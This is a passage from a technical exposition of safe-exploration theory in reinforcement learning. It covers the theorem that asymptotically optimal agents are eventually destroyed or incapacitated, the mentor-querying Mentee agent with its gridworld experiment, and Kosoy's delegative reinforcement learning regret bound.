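The other premise, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, is that no course of action in the true environment brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 1 on every step except for a 0 on every hundredth never has a value above about 0.994, which satisfies the assumption. The assumption does rule out near-maximal reward over stretches that fill the agent's whole horizon. People could violate it by giving the maximum reward forever and building an agent that recognises this. The agent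 could then stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues remark that this basically amounts to freezing its policy.

The Try Everything lemma follows from these two premises. If a recognisable situation keeps coming back, then for any plan that a program could carry out and any number of steps m, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out the plan for m steps from that situation infinitely often.

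Suppose a maintenance robot passes an unmarked switch every day. It has pressed the switch four times, nothing useful has happened, and it never presses it again. Suppose a second environment is identical to the true one until the fifth press, after which every reward is 1 forever. If a program can simulate the true environment, another can simulate this one, so it also belongs to the class. Since the robot never makes the fifth press, it sees the same things in both environments. But in the second environment, each time the robot passes the switch, it is one press away from a value of 1. Its actual value stays below 1 by some margin, because the true environment offers no way to get a reward of 1 forever. The gap between its actual value and the optimal value therefore never closes in the second environment, so the robot is not strongly optimal.

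The robot has to be optimal in the second environment even if it finds that environment completely implausible, because the definition covers every environment in the class. The first successful press could be the fiftieth or the millionth instead of the fifth, so no number of failures is enough to let the robot stop.

If heaven lies at the end of a fifty-step plan and γ = 0.9, its value at the start of the plan is about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.005, so even the best policy might not follow the plan. The proof therefore builds the plan up one step at a time. The robot must take the first step infinitely often, because in some environment that step alone leads to heaven. So infinitely often it has just taken the first step, and in another environment taking the second step at that point would lead to heaven. It must therefore take the second step after the first infinitely often as well, and so on up to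 the fiftieth.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that is guaranteed only to end up within ε of the best value, such as Kim and Lee's AIQI, if it faces the same class of environments. The proof still works whenever the agent's value in the true environment stays more than ε below 1.

### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

In the paper, an event is any set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the robot is crushed. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps k would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability ε. Otherwise the event "becomes inaccessible".

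Suppose that each press of the switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a machine that crushes the robot. By the lemma, the robot keeps pressing the switch without end, so its chance of survival shrinks towards zero, as it does under ε-exploration. In general, the probability that an accessible event has not happened after N attempts is at most (1 − ε) to the power N. This gives the first theorem: if the true environment satisfies the No Heaven assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

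The theorem for weakly optimal agents is similar, but it requires the dangerous situation to recur regularly, meaning on a positive share of all steps in the long run. If the robot came across the switch only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a weakly optimal robot, unlike a strongly optimal one, could ignore it forever, because the resulting losses would average out to zero over time.

Neither theorem strictly covers Thompson sampling if it is asymptotically optimal only in mean, but the second proof seems easy to adapt. If the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value tends to zero, so does the average of that gap over time. This could not happen if the agent regularly passed up a possible heaven.

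### What counts as destruction

The theorem holds for all events, so we can apply it without defining destruction, as long as some set of histories matches the idea. To persuade sceptics that such a set exists, Cohen and colleagues propose treating a person at a computer terminal as a probability distribution over answers. The event is then the set of histories for which this person, when shown one, would very probably say that the agent was destroyed.

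They regard this agnosticism as a strength because each simple definition has counterexamples. For example, a definition might count an agent as destroyed once all its later rewards are 0, even if it had first arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine. On some views of personal identity, that agent would have survived. An event with a simple definition might also become inaccessible for some obscure reason that has little to do with the agent's abilities.

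The paper calls an agent "incapacitated" when its destruction becomes inaccessible. It concedes that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had any way of destroying itself. But it argues that an advanced agent in the real world, like a person or an autopilot, loses a huge amount of capacity if it loses every means of self-destruction. Mental hospitals, for example, know that a pen gives a person the capacity to destroy themselves. Similarly, an autopilot that has no way of crashing the aeroplane cannot be steering it.

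This step is an interpretation that the proof does not depend on, and it has exceptions. The formal definition requires a plan of fixed length that works with a fixed minimum probability. If an agent kept making copies of itself, destroying all of them would take ever more steps, so any plan of fixed length would eventually be too short. The agent's destruction would then count as inaccessible although it had lost none of its abilities. An agent could also satisfy the condition because its surroundings had become safer, for example because someone had removed the switch.

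For other events, people may want the event to become inaccessible. If the event is that the agent releases a pathogen, it becomes inaccessible when someone destroys the last sample. The theorem doesn't determine whether the event will occur or become inaccessible. It only rules out a third outcome, in which the agent always has the means to cause the event but never uses them, much as a careful person lives around traffic, kitchen knives and high windows without being killed by them.

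### How far the result reaches

The theorem holds only in the limit, so it doesn't predict when an agent will be destroyed or incapacitated. The survival bound depends on the number of attempts, and the proof doesn't limit how long the agent may wait between them. Inq attempts long expeditions extremely rarely, and an asymptotically optimal agent might run without an accident for longer than anyone would use it. A finite record of safe operation is therefore not evidence against the theorem, and the theorem doesn't imply an accident within any finite lifetime. But the optimality guarantee that makes these agents attractive also holds only in the limit. Leike and colleagues give no rate of convergence for Thompson sampling, and suspect that concrete rates are impossible for such a large class of environments.

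The dependence on the class of all computable environments matters more. The argument requires the class to include an environment in which the fifth press of a switch leads to eternal bliss, and a designer who knows something about switches could leave that environment out. Generic restrictions on the class don't help much. If the designers assume that the environment is a deterministic Markov decision process, the agent needs only one press to learn what the switch does. But that press may be fatal, and the agent has to make it as long as the class contains an environment where pressing is worthwhile. To be safe, the agent needs specific knowledge that certain actions are never worth trying, which is the outside knowledge that Kosoy also considers indispensable.

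The class is also so large that no program can satisfy the strong definition in it. For any computable policy, there is a computable environment that computes the policy's next action and rewards only the others. Lattimore and Hutter used this to show that no deterministic computable policy can be even weakly optimal, though they left open whether a program with access to random numbers could be. In the Inq paper, Cohen and colleagues note that randomised programs cannot satisfy the strong definition either. The first theorem therefore applies directly only to idealised agents such as Inq. It is relevant to real systems to the extent that they imitate such agents, for example by seeking out whatever they understand least.

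Cohen and colleagues deliberately study advanced agents in a world that is neither fully observable nor finite, where they consider the problem fundamental. They argue that a result about finite Markov decision processes would let readers hope that the problem will fade as AI advances, as one might expect of crashes by self-driving cars.

Under the paper's assumption, an agent could escape destruction or incapacitation only by reaching heaven, where it could stop exploring. According to the paper, none of the existing agents would stop, because Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all satisfy the Try Everything lemma whether or not a heaven is accessible. BayesExp and Inq decide whether to explore based on how much information they expect to gain, regardless of the reward they are currently earning.

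### Comparison with low-regret learners

Kosoy pointed out that low-regret learners also enter the traps they meet. That older result is easier to dismiss, because no learner can guarantee low regret in a world with traps.

Asymptotic optimality demands less than sublinear regret, since it ignores what the agent has already lost. In the 2019 Inq paper, Cohen and colleagues recommended it for this reason. They conceded that an agent that "commits suicide" on its first step would satisfy the definition, but thought a learner could still be expected to make the best of whatever situation it is in. A year later, the same three researchers showed that even asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. They consider this result more significant because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker property than sublinear regret.

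Low regret and strong asymptotic optimality do not imply each other. Leike and colleagues give the example of a slot machine with one arm that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. An agent that pulls the bad arm on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses only 20 units of reward in its first million steps, so its regret is small. But it is not strongly optimal, because its value on each of those steps is at least 1 − γ below the optimal value. Conversely, an agent in a trap can be strongly optimal while its regret grows in proportion to time. The two kinds of agent also enter traps for slightly different reasons. A low-regret agent has to test an unknown action often enough to learn whether it is rewarding. A strongly optimal agent can never treat that question as settled, so it keeps testing the action for as long as it can.

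Giving the agent a more sensible prior, with almost no weight on a heaven behind the switch, can only delay the attempts. If the prior stopped them altogether, the agent would no longer be asymptotically optimal, which is what happens to AIXI. Leike and colleagues, who proved the result for Thompson sampling, had already advised caution about asymptotic optimality. They wrote that an agent with this property has to explore every trap "because they might contain hidden treasure".

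In the 2020 paper, one author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal and could not find out without jumping. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have tried, and probably died. Cohen and colleagues conclude that research on safe exploration needs a different formal goal, and they propose that an agent should do at least as well as a mentor who explores for it.

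## Letting a mentor do the exploring: the Mentee agent

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never takes exploratory actions itself. Whenever it has something to learn, it may hand the decision to a mentor. A mentor can also help a learner in other ways, which allow different mistakes.

### Ways a mentor can help

In Mentee, as in Kosoy's setting, the mentor acts for one step whenever the agent queries. The mentor has to be available but need not watch the agent between queries.

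A mentor can also name an action and leave the agent to carry it out. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, reserve "demonstration" for help that requires the teacher to execute the task, and call all other help "advice". In theory, it doesn't matter who carries out the action, as long as the agent obeys. A teacher giving advice may also suggest several actions and let the learner pick one, or judge an action the learner has already taken, though that judgment comes too late if the action destroyed the learner.

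Abel and colleagues (2017) and Saunders and colleagues (2018) proposed giving the mentor a veto. The agent does its own exploring, and the mentor has to judge every action before the agent takes it and block those that look dangerous.

Finally, a mentor can give demonstrations in advance. In Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning (2005), a teacher performs the task while a computer records it. The computer learns a model of the system from the recordings, finds a good policy for that model, and only then tries the policy on the real system. According to García and Fernández's *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the difficulty is what the agent should do in a state that no recording covers. The teacher is no longer available at that point, whereas an agent that can query its mentor could ask.

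### Early rules for when to ask

John McCarthy suggested in 1959 that a program could learn from outside advice. The "ask for help" rules go back to Clouse's dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), which later authors usually date to 1997. Under the uniform rule, one of two that Clouse tried, the learner queries on a fixed percentage of steps, spread evenly over its training. Because this rule ignores danger, a learner that queries on 5% of steps will face about 95% of the dangerous moments alone.

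Clouse's other rule uses Q-values, the learner's estimates of how much reward will follow each action in a given state. The learner asks for help when its highest and lowest Q-values are close together, because it then has no clear preference. This works badly in a maze, where a wrong step only causes a short detour. The true values of the actions are nearly equal, so even a learner that knew the maze perfectly would keep asking. Conversely, a learner that is confidently wrong about an action will not ask.

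Other rules are based on detecting bad outcomes. Hans and colleagues (2008) call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold. Their learner tries the actions it considers safe in every state, and the teacher's policy maximises the lowest reward still to come instead of the total. Trying every safe action in every state is impractical when there are many states. Geramifard and colleagues (2011 to 2013) check each planned action against a function that marks forbidden states, and let the teacher act if the action is unsafe. Someone has to write that function correctly, and the learner needs at least a partial model of the environment to predict where an action leads.

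The remaining rules treat unfamiliarity as the sign of danger. Hailu and Sommer's robot (1998) starts with an empty neural network. Each neuron covers a small region of states, and when the robot perceives a state outside every region, it asks the teacher and adds a neuron there. García and Fernández's PI-SRL algorithm, from *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), stores the situations the learner has been through and asks the teacher when the current situation is further than a threshold θ from the nearest stored one. They tested it on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and managing a simulated business. But the switch to asking is abrupt, and it may be too late to help a learner that has already crossed the threshold. In 2013 they and a colleague replaced the switch with a smooth curve, so that the learner becomes more likely to follow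 the teacher as it approaches unfamiliar situations.

García and Fernández's survey likewise criticizes most of these rules for judging risk from the current state alone, when it may be too late to react. A helicopter can be in a familiar position but already moving too fast to stop. As far as Kosoy knew, none of the rules had a regret bound, so nobody could say how many queries a learner needed or how much it would lose by asking fewer.

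### Asking or vetoing

Cohen and colleagues concede that a veto is better if the mentor can recognise risky actions as they arise, because it interferes only where something is wrong. They argue for asking the mentor instead because, in a complex environment, a mentor may be unable to recognise a very dangerous sequence of actions as dangerous, but still avoid it simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar.

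Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant with hundreds of valves, and some sequence of forty adjustments, each harmless on its own, causes an explosion. An experienced operator would never carry out this sequence, because it isn't among the modest number of routines that operators use. But if the agent proposed the steps one at a time and the operator could veto any of them, the operator might allow them all. If the operator does the exploring, the plant stays about as safe as it was before the agent arrived, whereas letting the agent explore under a veto makes safety depend on the operator spotting a danger that nobody has met before.

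A veto also takes more of the mentor's time. García and Fernández note in their survey that somebody has to monitor the learner constantly, and that people do this inconsistently. The same teacher may step in in one situation but not in a very similar one, and may change their mind about what is risky while the agent is still learning.

The argument for asking has limits too. It covers only the steps that the mentor takes. The rest of the time, the agent plans its own actions and can come up with the forty valve adjustments with no one to stop it, whereas a veto applies to every step. The mentor's good record also comes from completing whole routines, but Mentee decides at each step whether to query. The operator may open a valve intending to close it two steps later, and the agent may take over before then. And if the agent has brought the plant into a condition that no operator has ever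 seen, the operator has no routine to follow and can only guess.

### What Mentee learns

Mentee starts with two priors. One covers world-models and gives every computable environment some weight. The other covers mentor-models, which are policies that the mentor might be following. Each model π gives the probability of the mentor's next action after any history. Mentee updates the two priors on different evidence:

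w(ν | h) is proportional to w(ν) × the product, over all past steps, of the probability ν gave to the observation and reward

w(π | h) is proportional to w(π) × the product, over past queries only, of the probability π gave to the mentor's action

Suppose Mentee has two equally likely models of what the mentor does at a junction. Under the first, the mentor always turns left, and under the second, the mentor tosses a coin. If Mentee queries the mentor there three times and the mentor turns left each time, this outcome has probability 1 under the first model and 1/8 under the second, so the posterior on "always left" is 8/9. Mentee's own turns at the junction don't change this posterior, because they are not evidence about the mentor, but they do help Mentee learn about the environment.

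When Mentee doesn't query, it behaves like AIXI, following a policy that maximises expected reward under its posterior over world-models. Cohen and colleagues call Mentee idealised because nobody can carry out these calculations exactly. Their algorithm approximates the calculations to a chosen precision by looking only a limited number of steps ahead and evaluating only the most important models.

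The theory assumes realizability, meaning that the hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Both priors must also have finite entropy, a measure of uncertainty that BayesExp also relies on. The entropy of a prior w is the sum of w × log(1/w) over all hypotheses. Eight equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 3 bits. An infinite class can have finite entropy if the weights fall quickly enough. For example, weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on give 2 bits.

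### When Mentee queries

Mentee queries the mentor at random, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. It measures learning by information gain, as BayesExp and Inq do, but over pairs of a world-model and a mentor-model. Let G(m, 0) be the gain Mentee expects if it queries at each of the next m steps. To compute it, Mentee draws the mentor's actions from its weighted average of mentor-models and the observations from its weighted average of world-models, then averages the resulting change in its beliefs.

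The expected information gain shrinks as Mentee becomes familiar with something. Cohen and colleagues use the example of a slot machine with two arms, where the agent at first considers every payout rate between 0 and 1 equally likely for each arm. By their formula, the expected gain from pulling an arm is 0.28 bits on the first pull, 0.058 bits after ten pulls if half of them won, and 0.007 bits after a hundred.

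The query probability after history h is

P(query | h) = the sum, over m = 1, 2, 3, … and k = 0, 1, …, m − 1, of 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, (η/m) × G(m, k))

Each part of the formula does a separate job.

- **m** is the length of a stretch of queries. Some knowledge is several steps away. If the mentor needs five steps to reach an unexplored room, one query teaches Mentee almost nothing, but five in a row would show it the room.
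- **k** is a memory. G(m, k) is the gain that Mentee expected k steps ago from the m steps that began then. When a five-step stretch looks informative, its term therefore stays in the sum for all five steps, and the whole stretch has a real chance of taking place.
- **η** is a constant that the designer sets. G/m is the expected gain per step, and η converts it into a probability. The minimum stops any term from exceeding its share.
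- **1/(m²(m + 1))** divides up the total. For each m there are m values of k, so stretches of length m contribute at most 1/(m(m + 1)). That makes 1/2 for single steps, 1/6 for pairs and 1/12 for triples, and all the lengths together add up to 1.

Suppose η = 1, and Mentee expects to gain 0.3 bits from one query and 0.5 bits from two queries starting now. One step ago, it expected 0.6 bits from two queries. Single queries then contribute 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the query probability, and pairs contribute 1/12 × (0.5/2 + 0.6/2), or about 0.046. Mentee queries with probability at least 0.196, and longer sequences could add at most 1/3 to that probability.

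Inq uses the same coefficients, but it calculates what it could learn from its own most informative plan, which may well lead over a cliff. Mentee calculates what it could learn by following the mentor, so once it is sure that the mentor never goes near the cliff, the unknown ground beyond the cliff adds nothing to the query probability.

This rule also partly corrects a dogmatic prior. Consider the agent that is 95% sure it will end up in hell if it ever leaves its usual path. If its mentor is about to leave that path, Mentee could gain up to 0.29 bits of information about whether hell exists, so it has a fair chance of querying. Any reward the mentor then receives rules out the hell hypothesis. This works only for actions the mentor takes, so Mentee may go on fearing all the others without reason.

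### Why the queries die out

Mentee can't go on learning forever, because the information it can expect to gain over its lifetime is at most the entropy of its prior, which is finite. If time is divided into stretches of m steps, each hypothesis's contribution to the gain from a stretch is the logarithm of the ratio of its new weight to its old one. When these logarithms are added up, the intermediate weights cancel, leaving the logarithm of the ratio of the final weight to the prior weight w. The final weight is at most 1, so the total is at most log(1/w). Averaging this bound over the prior gives the prior's entropy.

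Suppose that the term for some length m, taken at k = 0, exceeded some ε > 0 infinitely often. Each time, the memory would keep the query probability above ε for m steps, so Mentee would query on all of them with probability at least ε^m. The term exceeds ε only if the expected gain G is at least mε/η. Each occasion would therefore add at least a fixed amount to the expected total information, making that total infinite, which is impossible.

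This calculation uses Mentee's own beliefs, but the result has to hold in the true environment. It does because of realizability, the assumption that the true environment and the true mentor together have some prior weight w₀ above zero. A bound that holds on average over all hypotheses then also holds for the true pair, but is 1/w₀ times as loose. With a weight of one in a billion, for example, the limit on Mentee's exploration is a billion times weaker, though still finite. The proof fails if the weight is zero.

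The sum still runs over infinitely many lengths, but those above M contribute at most 1/(M + 1) in total, however much Mentee expects to learn from them. So it is enough that the terms for the first M lengths go to zero.

### The two theorems

Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Mentee. Both rely on the assumptions above and on the horizon staying bounded, as it does with a constant γ.

The first theorem, limited exploration, is that the query probability tends to zero with probability 1. The second, mentor-level reward acquisition, is that

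lim inf of [ V(Mentee, μ | h) − V(mentor, μ | h) ] ≥ 0 with probability 1

as the history h grows. In other words, for any margin, there comes a time after which Mentee's value never falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin. It may be higher.

The proof of the second theorem compares two forecasts. Mentee's forecasts about the mentor's policy become accurate, because otherwise Mentee could still gain information from queries. Its forecasts about its own policy also become accurate, as they do for AIXI. Suppose that, infinitely often, Mentee's own policy is worth 0.5 and the mentor's 0.6. Since Mentee prefers its own policy, it must value that policy at least as highly as the mentor's. So it either values its own policy at 0.55 or more, or values the mentor's at less than 0.55. At least one of the two forecasts is then off by at least 0.05 infinitely often, which contradicts their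 convergence.

Each theorem would be trivial without the other. An agent that always queries matches its mentor, but it can never do better and takes up all of the mentor's time, while an agent that never queries may do terribly. Proving both theorems for one agent was new for environments this general. Where states recur, an agent can limit itself to actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state, but in Mentee's setting the state is the whole history, which never repeats.

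The mentor doesn't have to be skilled, so Cohen and colleagues avoid the word "expert". A poor mentor just sets a low standard for the agent. The theorems also don't bound the number of queries. An agent that queries with probability 1/t at step t would query infinitely often, even though that probability tends to zero. Like the results on asymptotically optimal agents, the theorems give no rate, so an operator can't use them to work out how long the mentor will be needed.

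### Safe exploration, unguarded exploitation

Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor. Cohen and colleagues want a mentor whom people trust not to cause the harm they are worried about, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. The mentor could also be an existing program that people trust to be safe but want to outperform. This trust is not part of the mathematics, since neither theorem assumes that the mentor avoids traps or concludes that Mentee does.

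On all other steps, Mentee has no safety guarantee. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalisation may lead to its destruction while it is exploiting, that is, doing what it believes will earn the most reward. Suppose that Mentee's best routine earns 0.4 per step, and there is a switch that the mentor never touches. Mentee's posterior gives probability one half each to worlds where pressing the switch brings a reward of 1 forever and worlds where it brings 0 forever. Pressing it then has an expected reward of 0.5 per step, which is more than 0.4, so Mentee presses it. It doesn't ask the mentor first, because the paper doesn't count an action as exploration when Mentee expects to gain from it.

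Mentee's beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the environment. If it sees the mentor walk past that switch a thousand times, it learns that the mentor avoids the switch but nothing about what the switch does. A human apprentice would guess that the mentor had a reason. Kosoy's design allows this inference, because each of its hypotheses combines a world with an advisor who behaves sensibly in that world.

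The performance theorem, like asymptotic optimality, concerns how well an agent does from the situation its past behaviour has led to, so it still holds after a disaster. Mentee is nevertheless better off than an asymptotically optimal agent, which has to try everything again and again. It takes a risk without the mentor only if its beliefs imply that the risk is worth taking, and a failure that Mentee survives makes it less inclined to try again.

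Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. By the time they stop, the child's beliefs should be accurate enough to tell which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. Mentee, by contrast, stops asking its mentor for help once it has nothing more to learn from the mentor's behaviour and its results, even if it still knows nothing about the things the mentor avoids.

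### The gridworld experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid containing walls, traps and dispensers. Each dispenser was at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 on each step. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 on every step from then on. The mentor was a program that knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

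In each of Mentee's mentor-models, the mentor chooses with equal probability among some subset of the four directions in each cell. There are 15 non-empty subsets per cell, which gives 15¹⁰⁰ policies and a prior entropy of about 391 bits. The real mentor followed one of these policies. Mentee planned six steps ahead with γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1. At this η, a stretch of queries gets its full weight in the formula once its expected information gain reaches 10 bits per step.

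On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. The last three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee queried the mentor on 6.7% ± 2.5% of its steps. Other random seeds gave similar results. Mentee's query probability fell slowly, and its approximate planner was slow to bring it back to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

The result shows that an agent can learn from a mentor who wanders aimlessly and still surpass that mentor, which pure imitation could not achieve. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the set-up also protected Mentee while it was exploiting. Mentee initially considered each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. An unknown cell therefore had an expected reward of −7.3 per step (a 1/4 chance of 0.75 and a 1/4 chance of −30), so no agent that maximises expected reward would step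 on it unprompted. If traps had given a reward of 0, the expected reward would have been +0.19, and Mentee would have had a reason to enter unknown cells by itself whenever it knew of no dispenser.

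## Delegative reinforcement learning: a regret bound in worlds with traps

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning bounds how much reward the agent loses while it learns and how often it needs its mentor. Mentee's theorems don't specify either amount, but they apply to a much larger class of worlds. Kosoy assumes that the true environment is one of N Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. The regret compares the agent with the best possible policy, whereas Mentee's guarantee compares it with the mentor.

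On each step the agent either takes an ordinary action or queries the mentor. After a query, it sees the mentor's action and the resulting state. The reward depends only on the state, and the agent knows the reward of every state. It doesn't know which states its actions lead to or how the mentor behaves.

### The sane mentor

Kosoy's conditions on the mentor use two properties of actions. An action is safe if it avoids traps and so doesn't reduce the value the agent can attain in the long run. An action is long-run optimal if it is the best choice for every γ above some threshold. Many safe actions are not long-run optimal. For example, a delivery robot that drives in circles for an hour wastes an hour of reward, but it can still do everything it could do before.

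The threshold matters because some good actions take a long time to produce their benefits. If a robot gives up all reward for ten steps to repair a worn joint, then earns 0.01 more on every later step, the repair is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.999. Kosoy's theorem applies only when γ exceeds the threshold in all N hypotheses.

A mentor is ε-sane if two things hold in every state:

1. The mentor takes only safe actions.
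2. The mentor takes some long-run optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

The first condition is demanding for a person in an unfamiliar situation, but the second is mild. With ε = 0.1, a mentor may waste almost nine steps out of ten. The second condition is needed because the agent can learn that an action is safe only by finding out that the mentor might take it. If the mentor never took the best action, the agent could not tell whether that action was fatal.

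### The algorithm

Each of the N hypotheses pairs a world-model with the policy that the mentor follows if that world-model is true. The mentor's policy must be ε-sane for that world-model. For each hypothesis, Kosoy's algorithm prepares a plan that picks, in every state, a long-run optimal action that the mentor would take with probability above ε. All hypotheses start with probability 1/N, and the agent then repeats the following steps.

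1. At the start of each interval of T steps, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, as in Thompson sampling, and adopt its plan.
2. On each step, look up the action the plan recommends. If the mentor would take that action with a probability above zero under every surviving hypothesis, take it. Otherwise, query.
3. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a query, the mentor's action.
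4. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η, and rescale the rest. If this removes the hypothesis behind the current plan, spend the rest of the interval on actions that all surviving hypotheses allow, and query wherever there is no such action.

In step 2, the agent works out what each hypothesis predicts about the mentor, without consulting the real mentor. Since the mentor is sane under every hypothesis, an action that the mentor might take under all of them is safe under all of them.

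Suppose an agent controls a furnace with three settings, "low", "medium" and "high", and considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, "high" is the best setting, and the technician who acts as mentor uses all three settings equally often. Under the second, "high" cracks the furnace, so the technician uses only "low" and "medium", again equally often, and "medium" is best. The hypotheses agree about everything else.

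If the agent draws the second hypothesis, it plans to use "medium". The technician might choose "medium" under either hypothesis, so the agent sets it without asking. If the agent draws the first hypothesis, it plans to use "high". The technician would never choose "high" under the second hypothesis, so the agent asks first. If the technician chooses "high", this rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent uses "high" without asking from then on. If the technician chooses another setting, the odds on the first hypothesis fall by a third. With η = 0.001, the agent discards the first hypothesis after eighteen such answers and uses "medium" from then on. If "high" was the best setting, the agent has then permanently given it up, but the chance of getting eighteen such answers in a row was about 1 in 1,500.

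The agent can make a worse mistake by discarding a hypothesis that correctly predicts a trap. Kosoy accepts this and describes the threshold as a way to let the agent take calculated risks. Without the threshold, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion could stop the agent from acting by itself, and the agent might keep asking the mentor almost forever while learning almost nothing from the answers.

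The check also treats all probabilities above zero alike. If a real mentor takes a fatal action once in a billion times, and the hypotheses reflect this, the algorithm counts the action as permitted and may take it whenever the plan includes it.

### The theorem

Let a = 1 − γ, so that the agent looks about 1/a steps ahead, and let A be the number of actions. The theorem also uses a measure of how much reward a recoverable mistake can lose. For each of the N hypotheses, Kosoy takes the largest absolute rate at which the best attainable value changes with the discount factor, over all states and all discount factors from γ up to 1. Let d be the average of these N rates. Roughly, a recoverable mistake loses at most d steps' worth of full reward. This average is small if the best policy settles quickly into its long-run routine wherever it starts.

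The theorem holds for any threshold η between 0 and 1 and any interval length T. There is a constant C, the same for all problems, such that the agent's regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most

C × [ ηN + d/T + √(aT ln N / η) + (aT ln N / η²) × (1/ε + A) ]

The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The second is the loss from switching plans between intervals. The third is the reward the agent loses by following plans based on false hypotheses, and the fourth is the reward it loses while the mentor acts.

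The designer can choose η and T. If η shrinks in proportion to a^(1/4) and T grows in proportion to a^(−1/4), all four terms shrink in proportion to a^(1/4). This gives Kosoy's corollary, which bounds the regret under each hypothesis separately:

regret < C × Ξ × a^(1/4), where Ξ = [ N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (d + 1) ]^(1/4)

The corollary requires a to be small enough compared with the other quantities. Its regret bound for a single hypothesis is N times looser than the bound on the average, because all of the regret might fall on one hypothesis.

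The bound on the number of queries grows in proportion to a^(−1/4). If the agent looks sixteen times as far ahead, the bound on its regret, measured as a share of the attainable value, halves and the bound on its queries doubles. In units of reward, the bound on the loss grows as a^(−3/4), which is slower than the horizon 1/a, so regret is sublinear in the horizon even though the world contains traps.

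### Why the bound holds

The proof first considers an imaginary setting in which a helper reveals the true hypothesis whenever the algorithm would otherwise discard it. The true hypothesis is therefore never discarded, so the agent takes an action by itself only if the real mentor might take it too. Every action there is safe, whether the agent or the mentor takes it.

Because the agent acts safely, it can be evaluated one interval at a time. In ordinary episodic learning, evaluating an agent this way hides traps, but here the agent ends each interval in a state whose long-run value is, on average, the same as that of the state it started from. The loss carried over from each interval is roughly a × d. About 1/(aT) intervals matter before discounting makes the rest negligible, so these losses add up to about d/T.

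The number of queries is limited because each one is informative. When the agent queries about an action its plan recommends, two hypotheses, each with a probability of at least η, disagree about the mentor. The plan's hypothesis implies that the mentor takes this action more than a fraction ε of the time, and the other implies that the mentor never takes it, so whatever the mentor does is evidence for one over the other. When the agent queries because the surviving hypotheses have no allowed action in common, at least one of them rules out whatever the mentor does. In both cases, Kosoy shows that the expected information gain is at least proportional to ηε. The agent starts with an uncertainty of ln N, so the expected number of queries is at most proportional to ln N / (ηε).

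The fourth term follows from this count. The proof treats the whole interval in which a query occurs as lost. It also compares the agent with one that has drawn the true hypothesis. That draw has a probability of at least η, so the comparison multiplies the term by another 1/η.

The agent can also lose reward without querying, by following the plan of a false hypothesis. It may learn nothing from a single interval of this kind, as when it uses "medium" in the furnace example, even if "high" would earn more. But the agent draws its plans at random, and every surviving hypothesis has a chance of at least η of being drawn. If the hypotheses agreed on the rewards of every plan the agent might draw, all these plans would be equally good, because each is the best under its own hypothesis. The agent would then lose nothing by drawing the wrong one. So whenever the agent expects to lose reward by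 drawing a false hypothesis's plan, it also expects to learn something from the interval. Since the information it can gain is finite, so is the loss, which gives the term with the square root.

The last step is to remove the imaginary helper. The algorithm can discard hypotheses at most N − 1 times, and each time it discards the true one with probability at most η. The probability that the real agent ever behaves differently from the imaginary one is therefore at most η(N − 1), averaged over the hypotheses. The same bound applies to the probability that the agent ever enters a trap, because it can do so only after discarding the true hypothesis. This bound covers the agent's whole infinite run, whereas the regret bound discounts later harm.

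### Why always querying fails

An agent that always queried the mentor would never enter a trap, since a sane mentor never does, but its regret could be large. Kosoy's example is a slot machine with several arms. No arm does lasting harm, so even a mentor who pulls arms at random is sane, as long as ε is smaller than one divided by the number of arms.

Suppose there are four arms, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0. The random mentor gets 0.25 per step on average. An agent that always queried the mentor would get the same, so its regret would stay at 0.75 however far ahead it looked. Kosoy's agent learns from the mentor only which arms are safe, and finds the best one itself. If the mentor pulls all four arms under every hypothesis the agent considers, the agent never queries.

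In this respect Kosoy's guarantee is stronger than Mentee's, because an agent could meet Mentee's by always querying the mentor. If the mentor is poor but sane, the standard for Kosoy's agent stays the same, but ε is lower, which makes the bound looser and allows more queries.

### What the bound amounts to in numbers

Take a small problem with ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and d = 9. Then

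Ξ = (1,000,000 × 2.303 × 14 × 10)^(1/4) ≈ 134

Kosoy doesn't state the constant C. If it is 1, a regret bound of 0.1 requires a^(1/4) to be 0.1/134. This makes a about 3.1 × 10⁻¹³ and the horizon about 3.2 trillion steps, or about 100,000 years at one decision per second. For horizons below 322 million steps, the bound is useless because it exceeds 1, the maximum possible regret.

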